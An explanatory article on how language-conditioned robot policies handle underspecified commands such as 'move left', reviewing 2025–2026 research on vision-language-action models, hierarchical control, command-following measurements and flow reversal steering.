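# Underspecified robot commands and the set of "reasonable" actions

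## What does a short robot command leave unsaid?

A command to a robot is underspecified when several different behaviours would satisfy it in the scene where the robot receives it. Such commands are common now that many robots take instructions in ordinary language. One of the simplest is "move left". For example, a person might type it to a robot arm at the edge of a table, whose empty gripper (the two-fingered hand at the end of the arm) is above the middle of the tabletop. From the robot's point of view, a carrot lies to the gripper's left and a small cube to its right.

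Those two words specify a direction and very little else. They don't mention an object, so the carrot may be the target or may just happen to lie on that side. They don't specify height or speed either, so the gripper could stay level, well clear of the carrot, or sink towards it, quickly or slowly. The arm might stop after a centimetre, directly over the carrot, or at the far edge of the table, and then close its fingers or wait.

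A short command can leave most of a robot's movement unspecified. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller that outputs seven numbers at every time step: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. "Move left" determines only whether one of these numbers is positive or negative. The robot still has to choose the size of that number and the values of the other six. Chen and colleagues observed that it chooses them largely based on the scene, typically moving left and down towards something it can grasp.

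### Robot policies

Roboticists call the function that chooses a robot's next movement a policy. They write it as p(a | o, l), the probability of each action a given an observation o and a command l. The observation is what the robot senses at one moment, mainly camera images and sometimes its joint positions. Because the policy depends on the observation as well as the command, the same command can lead to different motions when the robot sees a different table. Even at the same table, the policy can give several motions some probability.

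Most learned policies come from behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. People steer a robot through tasks by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Annotators then attach a line of text to each recording, such as "put the carrot in the pot". Training adjusts the policy to give high probability to the operator's movement when it receives the matching image and text. The text is much less detailed than the recording. "Put the carrot in the pot" covers a reach, a grasp, a lift and a release, but mentions none of them. Incomplete commands are therefore normal for such a policy, because its training pairs them with demonstrations that supply the missing details.

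Robot recordings are expensive to collect, so researchers usually start from a model that already handles pictures and text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as the answer to a question about the image. Further training on robot demonstrations turns it into a vision-language-action model (VLA), whose output encodes movements. In one version of their policy, Chen and colleagues divided the range of each of the seven numbers that describe a movement into 256 steps and assigned those steps to the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary, so the model produces movements the same way it produced text.

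The earlier training mostly contributes knowledge of what things are. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a VLA that can carry out "move coke can to Taylor Swift". It learned to recognise the singer's picture from web data and to move a can from robot data. The same kind of model fails at "untie the shoelace" if the robot data contained no such motion.

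Ye and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, favour a different starting point, a model pretrained on video. They call the result a world-action model (WAM): a robot policy trained to predict future video as well as actions. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, describe the contrast in terms of outputs. A VLA returns an action alone, while a WAM also returns a prediction of what the robot will observe next. With v for the predicted video, and leaving out some detail about past images and joint positions, Ye and colleagues split the policy into two factors:

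p(v, a | o, l) = p(v | o, l) × p(a | o, v)

The first factor covers how the scene will look on video over the next moments, given the command l. The second covers which movements would produce that video, and does not include l. On this account, the imagined video fills in whatever "move left" omits. For example, a clip of the gripper descending on the carrot implies different movements from a clip of it gliding across at constant height. In practice, the model DreamZero generates video and actions together in a single network, and the two match closely.

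### From a request to a command

People almost always want a robot to complete a task, such as clearing a table or making a sandwich, and moving the gripper left is only a step toward that. Many systems split the work between two models. A high-level model, usually a general VLM, reads the person's request and issues short commands to a robot policy, which carries them out.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes such a system for tasks like clearing dishes and rubbish from a table. Its high-level model takes the camera images and a request such as "can you clean up only the trash, but not dishes?" and outputs a short command such as "pick up the cup". The low-level policy, a VLA, receives this command instead of the original request, along with the images and the joint positions, and outputs the next sequence of movements. The high-level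 model runs again after one second, or immediately if the person speaks. In one trial, the robot had picked up a bowl when the user said, "that's not trash". The high-level model could connect "that" with the bowl because it had the current image as well as the words, and the robot put the bowl back down.

The high-level model and the policy fill in different omissions. A request to remove only the trash doesn't specify which objects count as trash (a paper cup, but not a reusable plastic one) or which to take first, so the high-level model chooses both. A short command like "pick up the cup" still leaves the policy to determine the angle of approach, the height and the grip. Shi and colleagues tried replacing the high-level model with an expert human who typed the short commands. The policy then performed almost flawlessly, so most of the system's failures seem to have come from choosing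 the wrong command rather than from physical execution. They also trained a single policy on the same varied requests without a high-level model, and it often went back to clearing everything off the table.

An atomic motion command, such as "move left", names only a movement. It carries less information than an object's name, but it can help when the policy doesn't recognise that name, so even a capable high-level model may have reason to use one. Chen and colleagues trained their policy on commands at several levels of detail, from whole tasks ("put the carrot in the pot") through steps ("reach for the carrot") to atomic motions and pixel coordinates in the camera image. In one comparison run, the high-level model could use only tasks and steps to get a screw onto a plate. It issued "grasp the screw" four times, and the policy, which did not recognise a screw by name, grabbed a corn cob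 twice and then a mushroom twice. Chen and colleagues suggest that "move up and left" would probably have worked better.

### Kinds of incomplete command

"Move left" is incomplete in its own particular way, and it helps to set it beside some neighbours.

| Kind | Example on the table | What is left open |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified command | "Move left", with a carrot on that side | Which of several behaviours to carry out |
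| Vague word | "Put the carrot near the cube" | How close counts as near |
| Ambiguous reference | "Pick up the cup", with two cups present | Which cup |
| False premise | "Pick up the banana", with no banana present | What to do instead, since no behaviour fits the words |
| Request for an outcome | "I want to clear the table" | Which objects to move, where to and in what order |

Underspecification, vagueness and ambiguity overlap. An ambiguous reference is one common way for a command to be underspecified, but "move left" is underspecified without referring to any object. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) separates vagueness, where a concept has no sharp boundary, from ambiguity, where an expression has two or more distinct interpretations. In a room with several tables, "move closer to the table" is vague about the distance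 and ambiguous about which table. The distinction matters in practice because the distances that count as near shade into one another, so any sensible one will usually do, whereas a robot told to fetch "the cup" when there are two may well bring the one the person didn't want.

*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) defines an instruction as ambiguous only if the missing information would make a robot guess hazardously or ask for clarification, which excludes harmless vagueness.

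Whether a command is ambiguous also depends on what is in front of the robot. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen tasks, treats "Pick up the cup" as ambiguous in a scene with several cups and clear in a scene with one. Earlier conversation can also resolve the ambiguity, since "the cup" would normally be clear after "Bring me the ceramic cup". The dataset deliberately leaves out such history to keep comparisons between methods fair. "Move left" depends on the scene in the same way, because placing a mushroom beside the carrot adds more behaviours that would satisfy the command.

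Researchers name these problems differently. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, say that an instruction has a false premise when it refers to objects or conditions absent from the scene, like the banana above. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, call an absent object a "missing referent" and keep "false premise" for a request that is already satisfied, such as "Turn off the monitor" when the monitor is off. Their "underspecified intent" is also narrow, covering instructions that fail to identify an object or a place, such as "Move that over there" from someone who isn't pointing at anything. "Move left" doesn't obviously fit that category, because it gives the direction but leaves out the rest of the behaviour.

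Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, distinguish requests that state an action ("Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl"), a result ("The banana should be in the bowl"), or only an intent ("I want to clear the table"). Stating a result leaves out the action but still specifies where the banana ends up. Stating only an intent leaves even the end state to the listener. In the running table example, the carrot might belong in the fridge and the cube in a toy box, or the person might need only half the surface and be content to see both pushed aside. Zhang and colleagues define a robot's task as driving the world into a goal *set*, meaning any of a range of acceptable end states, but a speaker who states only an intent has not described that set.

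### Why people speak this way

Full specifications are tedious to give and mostly unnecessary between people, because the listener can see the scene too. Linguists and philosophers have studied for decades how speakers leave things unsaid. John Searle analysed indirect requests in 1975, and the term "common ground", for information that speakers presume they share, goes back to Paul Grice's 1967 lectures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024). Xu and Wu's opening example, "Can you clear the table so I can work here?", is an indirect request phrased as a question about ability. It also relies on common ground, because it names neither the objects on the table nor a place to put them. Their participants left more for the listener to infer as tasks grew longer.

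In *Common ground*, a chapter of his book *Using Language*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) describes a father and son examining a conch shell on a beach. Each can see the shell and can see that the other is looking at it, so they can talk about it without first establishing that it is there. Someone standing beside a robot whose camera points at the table assumes a similar shared view. The carrot and the cube are in plain sight, so saying where they are seems pointless.

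Clark adds that a shared view supports some conclusions much better than others. Two people looking at the shell together have excellent evidence that it is between them, but poor evidence that it is six years old. At the table, the shared view makes the carrot's position obvious, but it is much weaker evidence of why the person wants the gripper on the left.

People also misjudge their common ground. Clark imagines that the father thinks the shell is a snail's and later asks his son about "the snail shell." The father learns of the mismatch only because the son replies, "What snail shell?" A policy that outputs only movements cannot reply this way, but the output of Hi Robot's high-level model can include a sentence for the robot to say aloud to confirm or clarify a request.

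## What does a robot do when told only to "move left"?

A policy that outputs only movements will respond to "move left" with some movement, even though the command leaves details unspecified. The simplest response would be to act like a game pad, sliding the gripper left at a constant height for as long as someone holds the stick to the left. At the table with the carrot and the cube, the gripper would pass over the carrot and continue towards the table's edge. Chen and colleagues trained their policy on commands of this kind and use the game pad as a contrast, because their robot usually did something else.

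### The observed movements

With an empty gripper, "move left" typically sent the robot down as well as left. At the example table, this means lowering the gripper towards the carrot. Similarly, "move down" made the gripper descend towards a nearby object instead of straight down.

When the gripper already held an object, "move left" could instead send it left and up, towards a container that could hold the object. The gripper moved left in both cases, but its vertical direction reversed, apparently because of what it was holding.

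The third example is the command "open gripper", which gives no direction. A game pad button for it would open the fingers immediately, and a carrot held just beside a pot would drop onto the table. Chen and colleagues report that near a container their robot might first move the gripper above it and then let go.

The policy received one image at a time from a camera that was not mounted on the arm. It had no joint positions, touch sensing or earlier images, so it had to determine from the current image alone whether the gripper was full.

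Chen and colleagues describe the robot as staying on a "manifold" of reasonable actions. They use the word informally to mean the set of actions to which the policy gives substantial probability because they belong to tasks that are common in similar training scenes. They trace the behaviour to correlations in the training data, where an empty gripper that moves left is usually moving to grasp something.

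Chen and colleagues describe this behaviour qualitatively, as a trend they noticed throughout their experiments, and illustrate it with a few annotated pictures. They write "typically" for the empty gripper and "might" or "may" for the other two cases. They don't count how often any of the movements occurred, so "typically" could mean 60% or 95% of the time. They also mention that the behaviour can go wrong, for instance when two graspable objects lie on the same side.

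### How the policy learned motion commands

The training data came from Bridge, a public collection of recordings of people steering a small robot arm, the WidowX, through everyday manipulation tasks. Its labels describe whole tasks rather than the separate movements within them. Chen and colleagues used other AI models to write much more text about the recordings, without changing them or adding new ones.

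The process begins by extracting three kinds of information from each recording:

- **Movements.** A program converts the arm's motion into short phrases with times attached, such as "move left" or "close gripper".
- **Objects.** Molmo, a vision-language model, lists up to four objects in the scene and marks their positions in the first image. Another model, SAM 2, then tracks them through the rest of the video.
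- **The gripper's path.** The researchers marked the gripper by hand in 100 images, trained a small detector on those and ran it on every image in the collection.

Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose VLM from Google, then divides the recording into subtasks. Its prompt contains the task label, the timed list of movements and the names of the objects. For "put the mushroom in the pot", the subtasks might be to reach for the mushroom, grasp it, lift it, move it above the pot and release it.

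Gemini then rewrites each subtask as a list of commands at different levels of detail. With the original labels, this gives six styles.

| Style | Example | What it tells the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Put the carrot in the pot" | The final result |
| Subtask | "Reach for the carrot" | The next step and its object |
| Atomic motion | "Move left" | A movement, with no object |
| Gripper trace | "Move along" a list of pixel positions | The path of the gripper across the image |
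| Point | "Grasp at" the carrot's pixel position | A relevant place in the image, but not the path to it |
| Combination | "Move left to the carrot at" its pixel position | Several of these at once |

The 38,000 task labels in Bridge became 206,000 subtasks and nearly 2 million commands. The text inevitably contains some errors. Gemini's prompt includes a warning that the detector sometimes picks out the wrong object, and an instruction to use the gripper's movements to work out when that has happened. Such mistakes probably affect atomic motion commands less than pointing commands, since motion commands don't depend on finding an object in the image.

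Training is ordinary behavioural cloning with one change. For each video frame, the training program looks up the frame's subtask. It then picks one command from the task label, the subtask and all the rewritten commands, each with equal probability, and uses it in place of the usual label. When the same frame comes up again, it may have a different command but always has the same movement.

In this procedure, each command applies to a whole subtask, not a single frame. Suppose an operator reached for a carrot by going left and then down, and Gemini summarized the reach as "move left". The policy can then receive "move left" with a frame in which the arm is already descending and the correct answer is to go down. Nothing in the training separates the direction from the operator's purpose in moving that way.

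Chen and colleagues trained two such policies, one built with the code of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, and the other from π0.5, a VLA by Physical Intelligence. The recipe therefore doesn't depend on one network design. But both policies learned from Bridge, so the evidence for "reasonable" movements comes from one collection of recordings and one type of arm.

The policy probably wouldn't show this range of behaviour if it were trained on just any collection. Chen and colleagues attribute the range to the variety of the recordings, since the new commands can only call up movements already in them. They say the method does not easily apply to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. Its demonstrations of a given task all follow much the same course, and the starting positions hardly vary. If every recording from a scene shows the same movement, a policy can reproduce it from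 the image alone and doesn't need to learn what "left" adds.

### A person steering the robot

To find out how much these commands can achieve, Chen and colleagues replaced the high-level model with a person. The person watched the robot, interrupted it when necessary and typed a new command in their own words. To refer to a place in the camera image, the person left a numbered gap in the text and clicked on the image to fill it.

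The person had to wait at least two seconds after each command. The delay made the comparison fair, because high-level models issue commands much less often than a policy outputs movements. It also kept the person from driving the arm by remote control with rapid, tiny corrections.

The tasks fell into four groups. Some resembled those in Bridge. Some put familiar objects in unusual positions, such as high above the table. Others depended on a spatial relation, such as which of two pots was on the left. The last group involved objects whose names never occur in Bridge. The person attempted the tasks under five conditions: with commands of any style, with only task commands, with only subtasks, with only atomic motions, and with only traces and points.

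With a free choice of style, the person solved nearly all the tasks. Among the restricted conditions, atomic motions gave the best results overall and task commands the worst. The best style depended on the kind of task:

- Traces and points did best with objects whose names were new to the policy. A click shows the policy where to go even if it can't connect the word "hammer" with anything in the picture.
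- Atomic motions did best on tasks that involved spatial relations.
- Task and subtask commands did not come first in any group, though they worked reliably for familiar steps such as reaching for an object that is common in Bridge.

Motion commands did surprisingly well, given that they are the vaguest of the styles and a person who can speak only every two seconds has few chances to add what is missing. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the movements described above. When "move left" already brings the gripper down towards an object, the person doesn't have to dictate the height and alignment separately. If the policy moved the gripper the way a game pad does, they would have to correct every overshoot after a two-second wait.

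The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. The person could see each mistake and issue another command, so success rates measure how well the person and the policy solved tasks together, not how often a single "move left" took the arm to the right object. Some atomic motions, such as "move right and down" and "move down and close", are also more specific than "move left", so a patient operator can use them to supply much of the missing detail.

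The poor results with task commands also have more than one possible cause. Chen and colleagues blame the labels, which they consider too vague and formulaic to produce the right behaviour in a new situation. But this policy was also trained on them relatively rarely, because training drew at random from a list of around ten entries, and only one was the original label. A policy trained on task labels alone might have followed them better. In a separate comparison on different tasks, a standard OpenVLA policy trained that way succeeded in about half of its attempts, so the labels themselves are probably a large part of the problem.

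The experiment shows that the commands influenced what the robot did. Nobody could have steered it through nearly every task if it had ignored them and followed the picture alone. Chen and colleagues present the result as proof that the commands are expressive enough when whoever issues them understands the scene as well as a human does.

### How often does the arm go the right way?

A robot that moves left after the command "move left" may have been about to move left anyway. In *Atomic Motion Coordinate for Language-Steerable and Force-Responsive Manipulation*, Zhai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be. They took recorded moments from a two-armed robot and changed only the text, keeping the camera images and joint positions the same. For each text, they calculated where the policy's next 50 actions would take the hand, without running them on the robot.

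The researchers tried this with a version of π0.5 that they had trained further on their own recordings. When the text named a single movement or rotation, the hand went the requested way in 50.5% of cases. Compared with what the policy did when it received no text, the command shifted the hand in the requested direction by at least 10 millimetres or 2 degrees in only 18.3% of cases. In many of the cases that looked correct, the hand would have gone roughly that way without any command.

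This π0.5 had no training on steering commands like those of Chen and colleagues, so its percentages are weak evidence about their policy, but the same method can be used to test both. If a gripper moves down towards a carrot on the left after "move left", the policy may be following the command, or it may be one that tends to move towards carrots whatever the command. To tell which, one has to return the robot to the same starting point and give the opposite command, or none.

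In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison using policies much closer to the one in question. They too started from Bridge, and their descriptions of the arm's movements come from the same line of work on labelling robot recordings. A language model wrote one sentence for each segment of a recording, such as an instruction to move down over a spoon until the gripper closes around it. They then trained five different VLAs on task labels with these sentences attached, and five controls on the task labels alone.

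Park and colleagues ran the test in simulation. They collected failed attempts and had a VLM write a correction for each, for example to move the gripper further right. They reran each attempt from the same starting state, once with the correction and once with its reverse. If the words had no effect, the gripper would end up further in the stated direction about half the time.

The figure was 52.7% for the control policies, which is close to chance, and 84.4% for the policies trained on movement sentences, with each of the five improving. The typical difference between the two runs also grew, from 0.15 to 1.74 centimetres. Both runs began in the same scene, so the scene alone can't account for the result. Training on descriptions of movement does seem to make a policy responsive to direction, as Chen and colleagues found by watching their robot.

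Responding to a direction did not reliably help the robot complete the task. With the correction, the newly trained policies rescued 12.1% of the failed attempts, while simply retrying with a different random seed rescued 14.4%. These results contrast sharply with the human-steering experiment, but the conditions were different. A person watching the robot can replace a command that isn't working, whereas here each correction came after the task label and stayed the same for the whole attempt.

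Park and colleagues criticize policies like the one Chen and colleagues trained as executors of predefined commands, which don't show that a policy can interpret free-form advice about how to do a task. "Predefined" is a little harsh, since Gemini chose the wording of the nearly 2 million commands and an operator could type freely. Still, Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that the skill doesn't extend far beyond the kinds of command in the training text. Most of the training sentences mentioned a direction, and very few mentioned a part of an object. When told to grasp a carrot by its green or orange end, the same policies chose the correct end no more often than chance.

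Some evidence also comes from outside Bridge. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies in simulated kitchens. One was trained on descriptions of subtasks, and the other on descriptions at three levels, from the whole task down to single steps such as lifting an apple. Both policies received six short movement commands in 12 scenes, with three attempts per scene.

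| Command | Distance required | Success, subtask training | Success, training at three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lift the object up" | 16 cm | 25% | 83% |
| "Lower the object down" | 16 cm | 14% | 75% |
| "Move the arm up" | 34 cm | 11% | 75% |
| "Move the arm down" | 34 cm | 11% | 78% |
| "Move the arm forward" | 24 cm | 6% | 56% |
| "Move the arm back" | 24 cm | 3% | 44% |

The gains are large and apply to every command on the list, but they come from only one training run of each policy, and the list doesn't include left or right. The gains make it unlikely that motion commands work only because of something peculiar to the Bridge recordings.

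The scoring rule used by Kim and colleagues can miss the behaviour that Chen and colleagues describe. Kim and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the arm finished far enough along the named axis. On "move the arm down", a gripper that descended 20 centimetres to a mug and closed around it would fail, while one that descended 40 centimetres towards no particular object would pass. Park and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues also measured only movement in the directions that the command names. All three studies therefore give frequencies only for the part of the movement that the words specify. For the rest, such as the descent towards the carrot or the rise towards the pot, we have only the description by Chen and colleagues.

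## How does the scene turn a bare direction into a particular motion?

Something other than the words must make the arm descend towards the carrot. In Chen and colleagues' prose explanation, the policy can estimate from the image which tasks are possible in the scene. The command makes some of those tasks more likely than others, and the arm moves in a way that suits the likely ones. Writing this as a formula separates what the command contributes from what the scene contributes.

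### The explanation as a formula

Let t stand for a task, such as grasping the carrot. The probability of an action a is then a sum over tasks:

p(a | o, l) = Σₜ p(t | o, l) × p(a | o, t)

The factor p(a | o, t) describes how the arm moves in this scene when it is doing task t. The factor p(t | o, l) is the task posterior, the probability of each task given both the observation and the command. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, splits the posterior in two:

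p(t | o, l) ∝ p(l | o, t) × p(t | o)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each task's value is the product of the two terms on the right, divided by the sum of those products over all tasks, so the values add up to 1.

The scene prior, p(t | o), is the probability of each task t given only the observation o, before the command. p(l | o, t) is the probability that a training frame with observation o and task t is labeled with command l.

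Here is the calculation for the example table, with the gripper empty, the carrot on its left and the cube on its right. The numbers in the second and third columns are invented.

| Task | Scene prior | Chance of the label "move left" | Product | Task posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the carrot | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.89 |
| Grasp the cube | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Return to the resting position | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.06 |

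Based on the image alone, the odds favour the carrot over the cube by only 5 to 4. "Move left" is 15 times as common on frames of carrot grasps as on frames of cube grasps, so the command raises those odds to about 19 to 1. (It appears on some cube frames because an operator sometimes swings left before going right.) Grasping the carrot from here means going left and down, so the arm most probably moves down as well, even though the command only specified "left".

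Each frame in Chen and colleagues' data has around ten possible commands, so the exact words "move left" would rarely have a chance as high as 0.3. But only the ratios between the label chances affect the posterior, so dividing all three chances by three would leave it unchanged.

Because the sum adds up probabilities, the arm makes a movement that suits the carrot about nine times in ten and one that suits another task the rest of the time. It doesn't blend the movements by aiming for a point 89% of the way to the carrot.

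Now suppose the gripper already holds the carrot and a pot stands on the left. Grasping the cube becomes very unlikely, because operators don't reach for a second object with a full gripper. The scene prior might be 0.6 for putting the carrot in the pot, 0.3 for setting it down where it is and 0.1 for returning to rest. If the chances of the label given each of these tasks are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.1, the posterior for the pot is 0.88. The carrot has to clear the pot's rim, so the arm moves left and up. The command is the same as before, so the change in vertical direction comes entirely from the tasks that the new image makes likely.

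The policy repeats this choice at every time step, from a new image and with no memory of the last one. Even Chen and colleagues' version built on π0.5, which predicts four movements at once, carries out only the first before it receives another image. Once the gripper has moved a few centimetres left and down, the new image makes the carrot task more likely, because in most recordings where an open gripper is low over a carrot, it goes on to grasp it. If the scene prior for the carrot rises to 0.9 and the other two tasks share the rest, the posterior reaches 0.98. A slight early preference for one task thus tends to reinforce itself, and the whole motion looks purposeful even though the policy stores no plan between steps.

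### What the formula does and doesn't claim

The formula is a reading of the policy's behaviour. Nobody has located a calculation of this kind inside the network.

The policy could match the formula without representing tasks internally. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the proportions in its data. Suppose that 89% of the training frames that resemble this one and are labelled "move left" come from carrot grasps. A policy that fits those frames well will head for the carrot about 89% of the time. It might do so by representing tasks, or it might have learned only which movements go with which combinations of picture and phrase. Its behaviour would look the same either way, at least in scenes close to the training data.

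The formula also simplifies by using the command to select the task but not the movement. If the carrot were the only object in the scene, "move left" and "move down" would both select it, and the arm would move identically after either. That assumption is probably too strong. Operators reach the same carrot by different routes, and Gemini based its commands on the movements in each recording, so "move left" should favour the reaches that began with a leftward sweep. Chen and colleagues also treat direction as relevant to the movement, describing actions "aligned with the commanded direction". Replacing p(a | o, t) with p(a | o, l, t) would allow for this, but it would separate the roles of the command and the scene less cleanly.

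### Why "reasonable" means "common"

Both terms in the posterior come from the demonstrations and their labels. The scene prior reflects what operators did at tables like this one. It also reflects how long they took, because the model trains on individual frames, and a slow grasp takes up more frames than a quick one.

The probability of each label depends on how Gemini described the recordings. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the step "reach for carrot" has several commands attached, including "Go right to the carrot" and "Move right and down". If Gemini had usually described such reaches as "move down", a bare "move right" would be less likely to produce them, even though the robot's recorded movements would be the same.

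"Reasonable" therefore means only that an action is common in such scenes, not that it shows good judgement. If the operators who collected the training data had always cleared tables by sweeping everything off to the left with a closed gripper, a policy trained on that data would respond to "move left" by sweeping the carrot onto the floor. Under the formula, that action would be reasonable. Common actions can also differ from what the person wants in less contrived cases.

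The more specific a command is, the less the scene prior affects the posterior over tasks. "Put the carrot in the pot" is very unlikely to be the label for any task except one, so the posterior concentrates on that task almost regardless of the prior. "Move left" fits many tasks to some degree, so the posterior depends more on the prior, which comes from the image.

### A direction without words

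If the downward movement comes from the scene, it should appear even without a motion command. *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this from a different kind of experiment. Its method never gives the policy the direction as text. Instead, it takes a crude motion expressed as numbers, such as "straight left at constant height", and converts it into a similar motion that the policy would be more likely to produce.

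The policy in these experiments, π0.5, produces movements by flow matching. It starts with random numbers and changes them step by step into an "action", which here means a chunk of consecutive movements that the policy outputs together.

Training works as follows. Take a demonstrated action a, and a set of random numbers z of the same size drawn from a standard bell curve. Choose a time s between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

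x(s) = s × a + (1 − s) × z

At s = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at s = 1 it is the demonstrated action. The straight path between them has the constant velocity a − z. The network receives the mixture, the time and the observation, and training adjusts its output u to make this squared error small on average:

‖ u(x(s), s | o) − (a − z) ‖²

The paths between many different pairs of noise and action pass through the same point, so the network cannot predict the velocity of each path correctly. Its best output is their average velocity. Where most of the paths lead to carrot grasps, that average points mainly towards carrot grasps.

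To generate an action, the program draws random numbers z, sets x(0) = z and follows the velocity in steps of size h:

x(s + h) = x(s) + h × u(x(s), s | o)

With a step size of h = 0.1, ten steps turn noise into a finished action. Only the initial noise is random, so in a given scene the same noise always produces the same action. Choosing the noise therefore determines the action, but it is difficult to know which noise to choose.

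### Running the flow backwards

Flow Reversal Steering finds a suitable noise by starting at the other end. The program sets x(1) to the crude motion and applies the velocities with the opposite sign:

x(s − h) = x(s) − h × u(x(s), s | o)

Ten backward steps produce noise, and ten ordinary forward steps from that noise produce the action the robot carries out. The procedure doesn't change the network, and it takes twice as many steps as generating an action normally.

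Tang and colleagues illustrate the result in LIBERO, the collection of simulated tasks that Chen and colleagues considered too uniform for training on motion commands. That uniformity matters less here because the π0.5 model in the example was not trained on the 90 tasks that the scenes come from. On a new task, it assigns some probability to many different behaviours.

One scene contains three bowls, a plate and a cabinet, and the task is to put the black bowl at the front on the plate. The researchers fed in straight motions along the main directions, such as forward and right, and used ten steps each way. At the start, with the gripper empty above the table, the resulting actions roughly followed the given direction but sank towards the bowls. Varying the direction could steer the arm to any of the three. Once the gripper held a bowl, the actions tilted upwards, as if to lift it. Later,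 one direction took the bowl to the plate and another took it to the top of the cabinet, which was wrong for the task but just as reasonable in the scene.

In a scene with three mugs and two plates, the arm could similarly go to any mug, always moving partly downward, and then to either plate. These tendencies match those Chen and colleagues describe for "move left", and the evidence is again a handful of illustrated scenes.

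### Why the crude motion comes back changed

The backward and forward paths differ slightly because the program takes only ten steps. Going forward from a point x to the next point y, it uses the velocity at x. Going backward from y, it hasn't yet computed x, so it uses the slightly different velocity at y. With infinitely small steps, the two paths would coincide and the robot would get its crude motion back unaltered.

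An error of this kind won't necessarily improve anything, but a simple case shows why it might. Suppose the typical actions form a single bell-shaped cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of the noise, and the network has learned the velocities perfectly. At each time s, a forward step multiplies an action's distance from the middle of the cluster by 1 + hc, and the matching backward step multiplies it by 1 − hc, where c measures how fast the flow is spreading out or contracting at that time. Together they multiply the distance by 1 − h²c², which is less than 1, and the two unmatched steps at the ends shrink it a little more.

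Over the whole round trip, the distance between a crude motion and the typical one shrinks to 97% of its original value with a hundred steps, 74% with ten and 16% with two. Larger steps therefore bring the motion closer to the typical one.

Real policies have many clusters, and nobody can calculate exactly how likely a large policy is to produce a given action. Tang and colleagues therefore tried an artificial case with four clusters in seven dimensions, where the probabilities are known. They trained a small flow-matching network on 10,000 points from the clusters and gave it 1,000 "crude" actions from the empty region between them. The round trip made the actions more probable. They moved a long way towards the clusters with two steps, less far with ten, and least with a hundred. Tang and colleagues conjecture that errors from the finite steps push actions towards regions of high probability.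 The single-cluster calculation is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't establish it for a large network with imperfectly learned velocities.

For π0.5 itself, the researchers used recorded LIBERO frames to measure how closely the returned action matched the original and how large the recovered noise was. More steps brought the returned action closer to the original but also led back to larger noise values, which the policy would seldom draw on its own. The team chose ten steps as a compromise, partly because that is the policy's default. Unusual actions corresponded to unusual noise: the demonstrated actions, which came from tasks this π0.5 had not trained on, led back to larger noise and were returned less accurately than the policy's own actions in the same frames.

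Step error may not be the only cause of the change. A crude motion specifies little more than a direction, so some of what looks like a correction may be the policy filling in values that nobody had really specified. In the simulated experiments, the program set the rotation to zero and the gripper to half open, but after the round trip both tended to suit the scene. On a real robot, the program computed noise for only the first five of fifteen movements and drew the noise for the rest at random, which left the policy to complete the motion based on the image.

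### Does the converted motion work better?

The natural comparison is with a robot that simply carries out the crude motion. For this test, Tang and colleagues had a VLM, Gemini-ER-1.6, choose the directions. At regular intervals it received a camera image and the task, then chose forward, backward or no movement along each of the three axes. It could also hand control back to the policy for delicate work such as closing the fingers on an object.

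Executing these motions directly helped on several tasks but lowered the average success rate below that of the unaided policy. Passing the same kind of motion through the flow raised the average, so the gain can't come from the VLM's directions alone.

It was clearest on tasks that the policy almost never managed. There were 42 tasks on which π0.5 alone succeeded at most once in 50 attempts, and on 11 of them flow reversal added at least 10 percentage points. Two older ways of steering did much less:

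- **Sample and rank** draws 16 actions from the policy and executes the one closest to the crude motion. It gained 10 points on only 3 of the tasks. If the policy rarely moves in the right direction, 16 samples may not include a single good one.
- **Partial noising** mixes the crude motion with random noise and then runs the last half of the usual steps. It gained 10 points on 4 tasks. Too much noise erases the direction and too little leaves the motion crude, and Tang and colleagues found the balance hard to strike.

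The overall level of success stayed low, however. On the 62 tasks from the LIBERO set of 90 where π0.5 was weakest, the results were:

| How the robot chose its actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 4.5% |
| VLM's crude directions, through flow reversal | 11.1% |
| Expert policy's actions, through flow reversal | 33.7% |
| Expert policy's actions, executed directly | 92.8% |

The "expert" is another π0.5, trained on these tasks. Its precise actions steer the weaker policy much better than the VLM's crude ones do. However, the last two rows show that passing good actions through the weaker policy cut their success rate by nearly 60 points. Flow reversal pulls every motion towards what its own policy usually does. This helps when the motion is only approximate and the policy has better versions of it, but it hurts when the motion was already right and the policy's usual motion is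 wrong.

The exact noise matters less than the general region it falls in. When Tang and colleagues added a little random noise to the values that came from the expert's actions, success stayed the same. To their surprise, adding much more, with a standard deviation of 1 or 2, raised success substantially.

On a real arm, a person steered π0.5 with six direction keys, a gripper key and a key that handed control back to the policy, using at most 40 presses per attempt. The researchers then used ten successful runs of each of six tasks to train a small network to output the noise that flow reversal had found. According to the project page for *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, π0.5 with this network succeeded in 80% of attempts on average without a person steering, compared with 20% for π0.5 alone.

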